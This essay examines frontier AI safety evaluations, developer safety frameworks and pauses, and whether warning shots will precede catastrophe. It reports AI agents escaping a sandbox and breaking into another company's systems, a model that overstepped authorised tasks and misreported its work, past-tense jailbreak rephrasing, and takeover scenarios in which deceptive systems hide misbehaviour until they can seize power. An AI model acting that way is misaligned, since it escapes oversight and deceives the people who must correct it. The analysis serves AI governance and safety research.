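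Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points out that Meta cited low scores on its own benchmark as a reason to think its model safe, and that better elicitation raised scores on that benchmark from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's argument for its safety was wrong. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on an AI research test, then at about 0.72 after allowing it several attempts. On part of another such test, Anthropic scored a model at 0.21 that METR had scored at 0.51. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they looked bad, so they show how large the errors can be but not how common they are. The techUK summary of the AI Security Institute's first trends report suggests that the problem is widespread in at least one field, since better scaffolding consistently raised scores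 on the institute's hacking tests.

To judge the risk of misuse, testers only need to get more out of a model than an attacker would, rather than find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because testers can have things that attackers lack, such as permission to train the model further on dangerous tasks or access to a version without safety training. A well-equipped team could probably outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a government's hackers. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief can then do everything the testers could.

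Outside testers often have little time or access. Some told Axios that they now got days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with limited use. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

Elicitation also improves after a model is released. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been available for many months when researchers found that it did much better if prompted to reason step by step. A negative result therefore becomes less reliable as new methods appear, even though the model stays the same. It takes even stronger evidence to rule out loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system acting for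 itself might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

### From a score to a harm

Even a realistic test with excellent elicitation yields only a score, and someone must explain what score would indicate danger. Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 and found that the companies mostly did not explain this.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It reported results for its o3 model on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI said the first test was becoming too easy to be informative, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it judged that o3 had not yet reached that point, or what result would have shown that it had. One of its systems also solved 70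 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI concluded that its models were not succeeding often enough to be dangerous, but again did not say what success rate would be dangerous.

Google DeepMind based its conclusion about biological and other weapons on six multiple-choice tests, and did not compare the model with people. Stein-Perlman thought the model's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but Google DeepMind did not publish its thresholds. Anthropic had said that one biology test was so easy that it could no longer rule anything out. It used the same test in its next report and noted only that its models were below the threshold.

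The companies may still have been right. A person with good written instructions still has to obtain materials, find somewhere to work and master techniques that are hard to learn from text, so an expert score on a written test may not mean that a model could enable someone to build a working weapon. But that argument applies even to a perfect score, so a company that relies on it should say which further test would measure the missing skills. Otherwise, no result on a written test could count as a warning.

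Tests also become outdated quickly as models improve. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75 per cent on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Once a model passes such a test, its developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, though passing doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous.

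Stein-Perlman made this criticism in 2025, and companies have since added harder exercises. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Fable 5.2.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in pre-release tests and how it behaves in real use. They conclude that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and they give three main reasons.

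Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are named after. A model can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut that would be useless in practice. Good test results also fail to predict behaviour with real users. In one study, language models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on benchmarks. Testers also cannot foresee every way something might go wrong. Some models that refused a harmful request would answer it when someone rephrased it in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

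Shortcuts make a model look more able than it is, and so do tidy tasks like those in METR's benchmark, where agents had much longer time horizons than on OpenAI's everyday work. Weak elicitation and unforeseen uses make a model look less able than it is. Somebody buying an AI system for an office mainly has to worry about overstated ability, but for dangerous capabilities, understating ability is usually the more serious mistake. Evidence that benchmarks generally overstate models' abilities is therefore little comfort.

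Developers also test only at intervals, while development continues. They therefore look for precursors, which are easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks the precursors, they assume that they can safely continue until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart object that a precursor might appear at the same time as the dangerous skill, or so shortly before it that no test falls in between. If a model passed a test when a dangerous skill was two doublings of the time horizon away, the skill would arrive in about seven months at the recent pace. A developer that tests once a year could then miss the warning.

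Tests before release can come too late in another sense. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks that now emerge during a model's development, and says progress has outpaced several practices used to manage them. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore argues that outside testing should take place during training. At least in Britain, access has instead been narrowing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

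### Tests as one layer among several

People who design evaluations argue that lower bounds on a model's capabilities are useful, and that developers have other protections, including filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model. Few would claim that a model is proven safe because a test found no dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues proposed tests on these terms. Kaur goes further and argues that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, since a test of modest size can meet a clear statistical standard for common harms. Even Barnett and Thiergart value evaluations as shared reference points when governments and companies debate what to do. Without tests, these decisions would depend on developers' impressions of their own models.

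This is a good defence of running tests, but how much protection layers give depends on how a developer arranges them. In a hypothetical group of 100 dangerous models, a test misses 20, and safeguards fail for one model in ten. If the developer applies the safeguards only after a worrying test result, the 20 missed models have none and the safeguards fail for 8 of the other 80, so 28 are released without working safeguards. If every model gets the safeguards regardless of its test result, that number is 10. If the developer also withholds every model that the test catches, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, it is 2.

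In many safety frameworks, a test result decides whether the stronger safeguards apply. If the test misses a capability, two layers of protection fail at once, the test and the safeguards it would have triggered. The precautionary decisions of 2025 reduced this problem by switching safeguards on before tests had settled whether they were needed. Defenders who appeal to layers of protection therefore have reason to want safeguards that do not depend on a test result, especially for rare and catastrophic harms, where the statistics are weakest.

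### Results that should change people's minds

A developer that says a model lacks a dangerous capability can state what success rate it means and how many independent trials support the claim. If there are too few trials for that rate, people should reject the claim without waiting for an incident. For example, 100 trials with no successes support a claim that the rate is below about 3 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent.

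A fair test of a developer's elicitation would be whether an outside team, using tools anyone can obtain, can get a released model past a threshold within six months of the developer reporting that the model was below it. If the team succeeds, people should stop accepting that developer's negative results in the same field until the developer has repeated the evaluations with the better method. If investigators trace even one serious attack to an ability that evaluators had declared absent, that should be enough to withdraw the claim for that model and reopen it for others that passed the same test.

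Researchers could check whether test scores track harm by asking novices to carry out harmless laboratory work that uses the same skills as weapon-making, some with a model's help and some without. If the helped group does much better with a model that written tests had placed below the danger threshold, developers should stop using those tests to clear models. They should also stop treating high scores on the tests as evidence of danger if models that score at expert level give novices no practical help.

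Sceptics of evaluations should also say what would change their minds. Suppose independent teams get several months with each new model, a version without safety training and permission to train it further. If over several releases they rarely get scores much higher than the developer's, the charge that companies underestimate their models through poor elicitation would lose most of its force. Barnett and Thiergart's concern about systems that act for themselves would remain, because it does not depend on how skilled the human testers are.

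## Whether developers will stop when a test fails

A test that finds a dangerous capability protects nobody unless the developer acts on the result. People who rely on evaluations assume the developer will add safeguards, delay the release or halt work on the model. Since 2023 developers have promised to do so in safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can change. Anthropic withdrew the strongest such promise in February 2026. Over the next seven months, Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held back models they could have released.

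### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, notes that Anthropic later deleted this financial promise, and that none of the four other companies whose frameworks they reviewed had made a similar one.

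Anthropic made smaller changes before it dropped the pause itself. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive unaided into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For the narrower security standard, it argued that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

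Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

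According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some now think such promises are worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on what other companies did. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the old commitment applied regardless of other developers, but says it always meant the policy to change over time. The promise was unconditional, but because Anthropic could revise it, it gave little protection against a change of mind.

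### What the policies require now

| Policy | What a bad result requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Stronger safeguards for some capabilities; a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model rated High without sufficient safeguards; for a model rated Critical, safeguards during development too | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee |
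| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general release without an adequate safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough | "The appropriate corporate governance body" |

Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that can replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause if it is in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest.

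The requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* apply whatever rivals do, except that OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman considers this version of the framework clearer than the last but not "much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

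A company can also keep its promise but reinterpret the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if the pace doubles and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July it specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace comes close to this definition, but its range was so wide that Anthropic's promises to delay may depend on a number nobody knows to within a factor of two.

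### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed work several times in 2026. In late July, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and reports that new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

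The next slowdown is the clearest case of a developer following its written rule after a worrying evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It suspended all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

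The slowdown was short. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and launched it the same month. The release did not break the framework, which allows developers to sell even a Critical model if it has sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

On 26 September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, six days after an agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) summarises press reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but that staff did not stop the training run until two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said it expected teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes. If that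 rule covered this run, staff were about two hours late. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline training environments and the resumption of frontier training.

Two days after the second pause began, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised tasks and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

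This decision is hard to explain if safety promises are worthless, because OpenAI gave up a product that it expected to be much better at working without human help. But the sacrifice was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that month. Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. The failed tests measured how GPT-6.1 behaved, not whether it had a dangerous capability, so the decision is weaker evidence about whether developers will stop when a model crosses a capability threshold.

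In April, Anthropic also kept a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. It had dropped the promise to pause two months earlier. A company can act more or less cautiously than its policy requires.

These cases are too few to establish a habit. OpenAI has stopped or slowed four times, counting its two pauses, its August slowdown and the cancelled release. Even if it had faced only four bad results and acted on them all, the calculation that testers use for a run of failures would leave a true rate of acting as low as 47 per cent plausible. Outsiders also don't know how many bad results there were, because a company has much more reason to announce a pause than to announce that it ignored a warning.

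### What the resignations add

Employees can see warnings that outsiders cannot. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in a post on X that called for a pause in development. *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken".

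OpenAI told Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the recent training pause, and an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic had been calling for regulation for years. The report describes both companies as using Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed money from investors. A pause is weaker evidence of restraint if it helps a company attract investors.

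The resignations are evidence against the assumption, because both men knew their companies from the inside and had lost confidence in them. But neither resignation is a documented case of managers releasing a model that had failed a required test.

### Whether the frameworks promise too much

Collman and colleagues object to the frameworks even if developers follow them faithfully. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, they argue that the frameworks imply more confidence than anyone has. Developers list the dangers they can foresee, test for them and prepare responses, but they do not estimate how likely they are to have overlooked a danger, missed it in testing or failed to contain it.

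Small chances of failure at each step add up quickly. If a developer had a 90 per cent chance each of foreseeing, detecting and containing a given danger, 27 per cent of dangers would still get through. A 10 per cent chance that managers would ignore the warning would raise the figure to 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Collman and colleagues want companies to publish real ones. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

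They also found a contradiction in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any substantial threat, yet it excluded highly persuasive AI because nobody understood the danger well enough. This resembles the mistake of the CDO analysts before 2008, who treated a danger missing from their data as small.

Defenders of the frameworks reply that an imperfect commitment is better than none. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments should set basic safeguards now and strengthen them later, rather than wait for perfect ones. Anthropic says its policy pushed staff to finish safety work that commercial priorities might otherwise have delayed. It also applied protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, which supports this claim.

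Both sides can be right, because a framework may improve a company's conduct and still make everyone else too relaxed. Anthropic has since moved towards what its critics wanted, in the same policy rewrite that removed its promise to pause. Its regular risk reports must now assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, although the policy does not require a number.

### Why competition can defeat a sincere promise

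Developers may break a promise to pause even if they all want to keep it. Suppose that two developers each value a joint pause at 10, racing while the other pauses at 6, racing while the other races at 4, and pausing alone at 0. Both would most like to pause together. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, a pause is the better choice only if

10q > 6q + 4 × (1 − q), so q > 1/2

A developer that trusts its rival less than that will race. The problem grows with the number of rivals. If one defector can spoil the pause, all the rivals must pause for it to work. With four rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent. Each company's decision then depends on what it expects the others to do, much as Keynes described for investors.

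Companies could raise that expectation by agreeing on a pause and letting outsiders verify it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026), he wrote of his fears about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and swarms of AI agents. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by backing independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI has told reporters that it talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

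Such talks are legally risky because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies therefore have a real reason to be cautious about a joint pause, though the law doesn't prevent any of them from pausing alone.

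On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and what evidence would satisfy it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, so it is as poor a guide to sudden changes in ability as the loss is.

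### A stop that would count

The best confirmation that developers will stop would be an expensive stop that nobody forced. A developer would publish a threshold and the safeguards it requires, find that a new model had crossed the threshold, and hold it back for at least three months while a rival sold a better one. If two companies did this without pressure from a public incident, people could reasonably rely on the assumption for those companies. OpenAI's August slowdown met part of this standard, but it was short and came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

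If a developer even once releases a model past its own threshold without the required safeguards, people should no longer assume that it will stop when a test fails. The same applies if it loosens a threshold after testing has indicated that a new model would cross it. A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so may be acting within its policy, but nobody should then count on that policy to stop it in a race. Anthropic's rules would make such a decision visible. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, its published risk report must explain the comparison, and its board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

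Regulators who lose confidence in a developer for any of these reasons could still use its test results, but they would need the legal power to stop a release themselves.

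## The case for and against expecting warning shots

People who doubt that developers will stop on their own often expect governments to step in once a warning shot has shown everyone the danger. This expectation combines three claims: an AI incident short of catastrophe will come first, people will recognise what it means, and they will respond in a way that reduces the larger danger. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 51 per cent sure of all three.

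People also disagree about how bad an incident must be to count as a warning shot. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an online debate about how advanced AI will arrive, one participant had assumed that someone would have to die or millions of dollars be lost. Another would count anything that could create consensus among experts, even a fault that developers found during training. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, another forum discussion, used a stricter test, requiring the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed the risk. One participant replied that COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning of worse pandemics.

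### How the expectation formed

The debate began in October 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued against waiting for a signal in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted his warning that people who wait for certainty will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent if the three had acted independently. The students in groups had made what Keynes called a conventional judgment, each taking the others' calm as information. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are less afraid of wasting effort than of looking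 foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. He argued that nothing would do the same for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful. According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he suggested in 2019 that a limited disaster would lead countries to cooperate and put safety first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions which warning shots to expect and how to prepare for them.

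The main decision that this expectation permits is to wait. Before he called for developers to pace the frontier, Dario Amodei had written that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. That is a sensible position if the evidence will arrive in time. Suppose that a precaution costs c, a catastrophe costs L, and the danger is real with probability p. Let w be the chance that a real danger gives a warning that people recognise and act on in time. If the precaution always works, acting now is cheaper than waiting when

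c < p × [w × c + (1 − w) × L]

The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting, because people pay c later if the warning works and lose L if it does not. If p is 10 per cent and w is 51 per cent, a precaution is worth taking now if it costs less than about 5 per cent of the loss. If w is 90 per cent, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that even people who are confident of a warning should take cheap precautions before it comes.

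### Why weaker systems might fail first

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the basic argument for expecting an early incident. Weaker systems are worse at anticipating when people will catch and correct them, so if AI systems tend to seek power against their developers' wishes, people should see early ones lying, breaking out of test environments or taking resources without permission.

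Overconfidence should also make failed attempts happen earlier. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems are secretly planning to seize power and that each needs ten years to prepare. Their estimates of the time they need are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident system acts first, after about three and a half years on average, and probably fails.

This simple model assumes that the systems make independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the first attempt comes on average after

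10 − 2 × k × √(1 − ρ) years

where k is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest estimate typically falls below the average.

| Number of systems | k | First attempt, independent errors | First attempt, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years | 8.0 years |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years | 9.5 years |

A thousand very similar AI systems give less warning than ten independent ones. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who started the debate in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, expects advanced systems to be very alike, perhaps copies of one model. If one were deceptive, the rest probably would be too, and they could all wait for the best moment to act. Another participant replied that developers will train systems differently for different jobs. An AI system might also deceive people for a smaller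 goal than world domination, such as getting a chief executive to hand over the company's money.

*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* doubts that even a lone system would give itself away. It argues that few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to take over, and that those few would probably know this and wait. It gives only about a 5 per cent chance to a system gambling on a takeover and failing partway. One commenter asks whether the same is true of humans, who often do frightening things without being able to take over a country, and expects AI employees to embezzle funds and AI soldiers to desert.

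The likelihood of warning shots depends largely on the order in which AI systems develop the abilities to seize power, deceive people and judge their own chances. People should see clumsy takeover attempts first if deception and self-assessment develop late, whereas if they develop early, the first attempt may succeed even though every ability improved gradually.

Human criminals are a more reliable source of early incidents. Far more people want to rob a bank than to take over a country, and robbing a bank is easier. Serious misuse of AI should therefore appear well before anyone can use AI to take over a country. But such a crime would be little evidence of whether AI systems themselves can be trusted.

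The response to early failures can also make later ones harder to see. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra describes a company that catches its model misbehaving and penalises the behaviour in training. Staff then detect less misbehaviour, but a swift and complete takeover would still earn the model the highest reward, because nobody could punish it afterwards. Penalties may therefore favour models that wait to misbehave until they can take over. Carlsmith similarly argues that a model punished for lying may learn to avoid only detectable lies. A fall in the number of incidents could mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding misbehaviour.

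### Whether people would recognise one

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that the idea is circular, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to worry after a warning shot is therefore promising only to worry once an incident convinces them. People call an incident a disaster if it does serious harm, and sceptics can call it a minor bug if it does none.

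Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats seemed funny because Sydney could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the chatbot, people shared jokes about it, and similar behaviour in later models was no longer news. Gwern compares this with the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents, in which staff see repeated faults cause no harm and conclude that such faults are safe.

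*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Nate Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not move against humanity so clumsily that people could stop it. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

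Soares and Yudkowsky also think developers are badly placed to learn from failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to details such as worn wiring and the cabin's pure-oxygen atmosphere. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually trains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. By August 2025 models had lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and Soares and Yudkowsky described the world's response as "a collective shrug".

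That muted reaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the results came from contrived laboratory tests, as Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge, and people may react differently to an AI system that does real damage. But real damage can be hard to interpret too. In a scenario imagined by some campaigners for a pause in AI development, an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators identify the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

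Reporting laws could help, but the main ones usually apply only after harm has occurred. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), this is true of both the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but not the harm, which happens elsewhere, so a clear warning could go unreported.

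### What institutions do after a shock

Defenders of the expectation say that shocks move institutions more than forecasts do, and history supports them. Americans had read about Soviet advances in rockets and nuclear weapons without much alarm until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year Congress had passed a law putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had tripled.

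The nuclear industry ignored a near miss but learned from an accident. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the cooling water before correcting the problem. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not go out in time. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but regulators tightened requirements for operator training, and by the end of the year the industry had set up a body to inspect plants and share lessons.

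Sputnik is a less comforting precedent than Three Mile Island, because the United States responded to it by racing. An AI incident could likewise persuade a government that it must build more powerful systems before its rivals do. One MIRI staff member's rough guess was that an early AI disaster would have an 85 per cent chance of making no major difference, a 12 per cent chance of making things much worse and a 3 per cent chance of making them much better. The staff member warned that colleagues would give very different numbers.

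Tan uses a model to show why a warning might not slow a race. Two rivals want to deploy a system that is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. A catastrophe costs each rival D, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are

Winner: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Loser: −(1 − π) × D

A rival would rather deploy first than lose if V exceeds I/π. D doesn't affect this threshold, because both rivals suffer the catastrophe whichever one deploys. If I is 10 and π is 80 per cent, each rival is willing to deploy when V exceeds 12.5, whether D is 100 or 200. A single decision-maker who had to count both rivals' losses would deploy only if V exceeded 62.5 when D is 100, or 112.5 when D is 200. A warning that doubles everyone's estimate of D therefore makes the race look worse for the world but doesn't slow it.

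This conclusion holds only if the warning does not change π. If the incident also cuts the rivals' confidence in a safe deployment from 80 to 50 per cent, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, and they should wait longer. But Tan notes that a warning could speed up the race if each rival thinks its own system is safer than the other's. A severe enough shock could also lead governments to require developers to post a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system, or to share the winner's gains. Either measure would weaken the incentive to deploy first.

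Preparation can decide how governments respond to a warning shot. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to do so, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if people in government were ready. Soares and Yudkowsky contrast this with COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

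Some campaigners reject the hope that a disaster will come to their aid. They find it callous, and they argue that people will respond to an incident only as far as earlier persuasion has prepared them to understand it. Others accept that windows of opportunity exist and suggest drafting policies now for use when one opens. Both groups would do much of the same preparation, but the second would hold some proposals in reserve.

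Leaders might also act without any warning shot. In other fields, politicians could often wait for a disaster because it was unlikely to kill them, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill everyone. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat it like a possible war. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, which supports the idea that a forecast can be enough, although the American government responded to that forecast by building the bomb.

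### An AI-caused pandemic as a test case

In 2026 researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for an effective warning shot. They applied the first seven to several possible disasters, including a pandemic someone starts with the help of AI. They left out the eighth, an available response, because it depends little on the kind of disaster.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-caused pandemic |
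|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes, because safeguards against misuse are imperfect |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Doubtful |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens too fast for people to get used to it | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a large part | Doubtful |
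| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Met by an available response | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Depends on earlier preparation |

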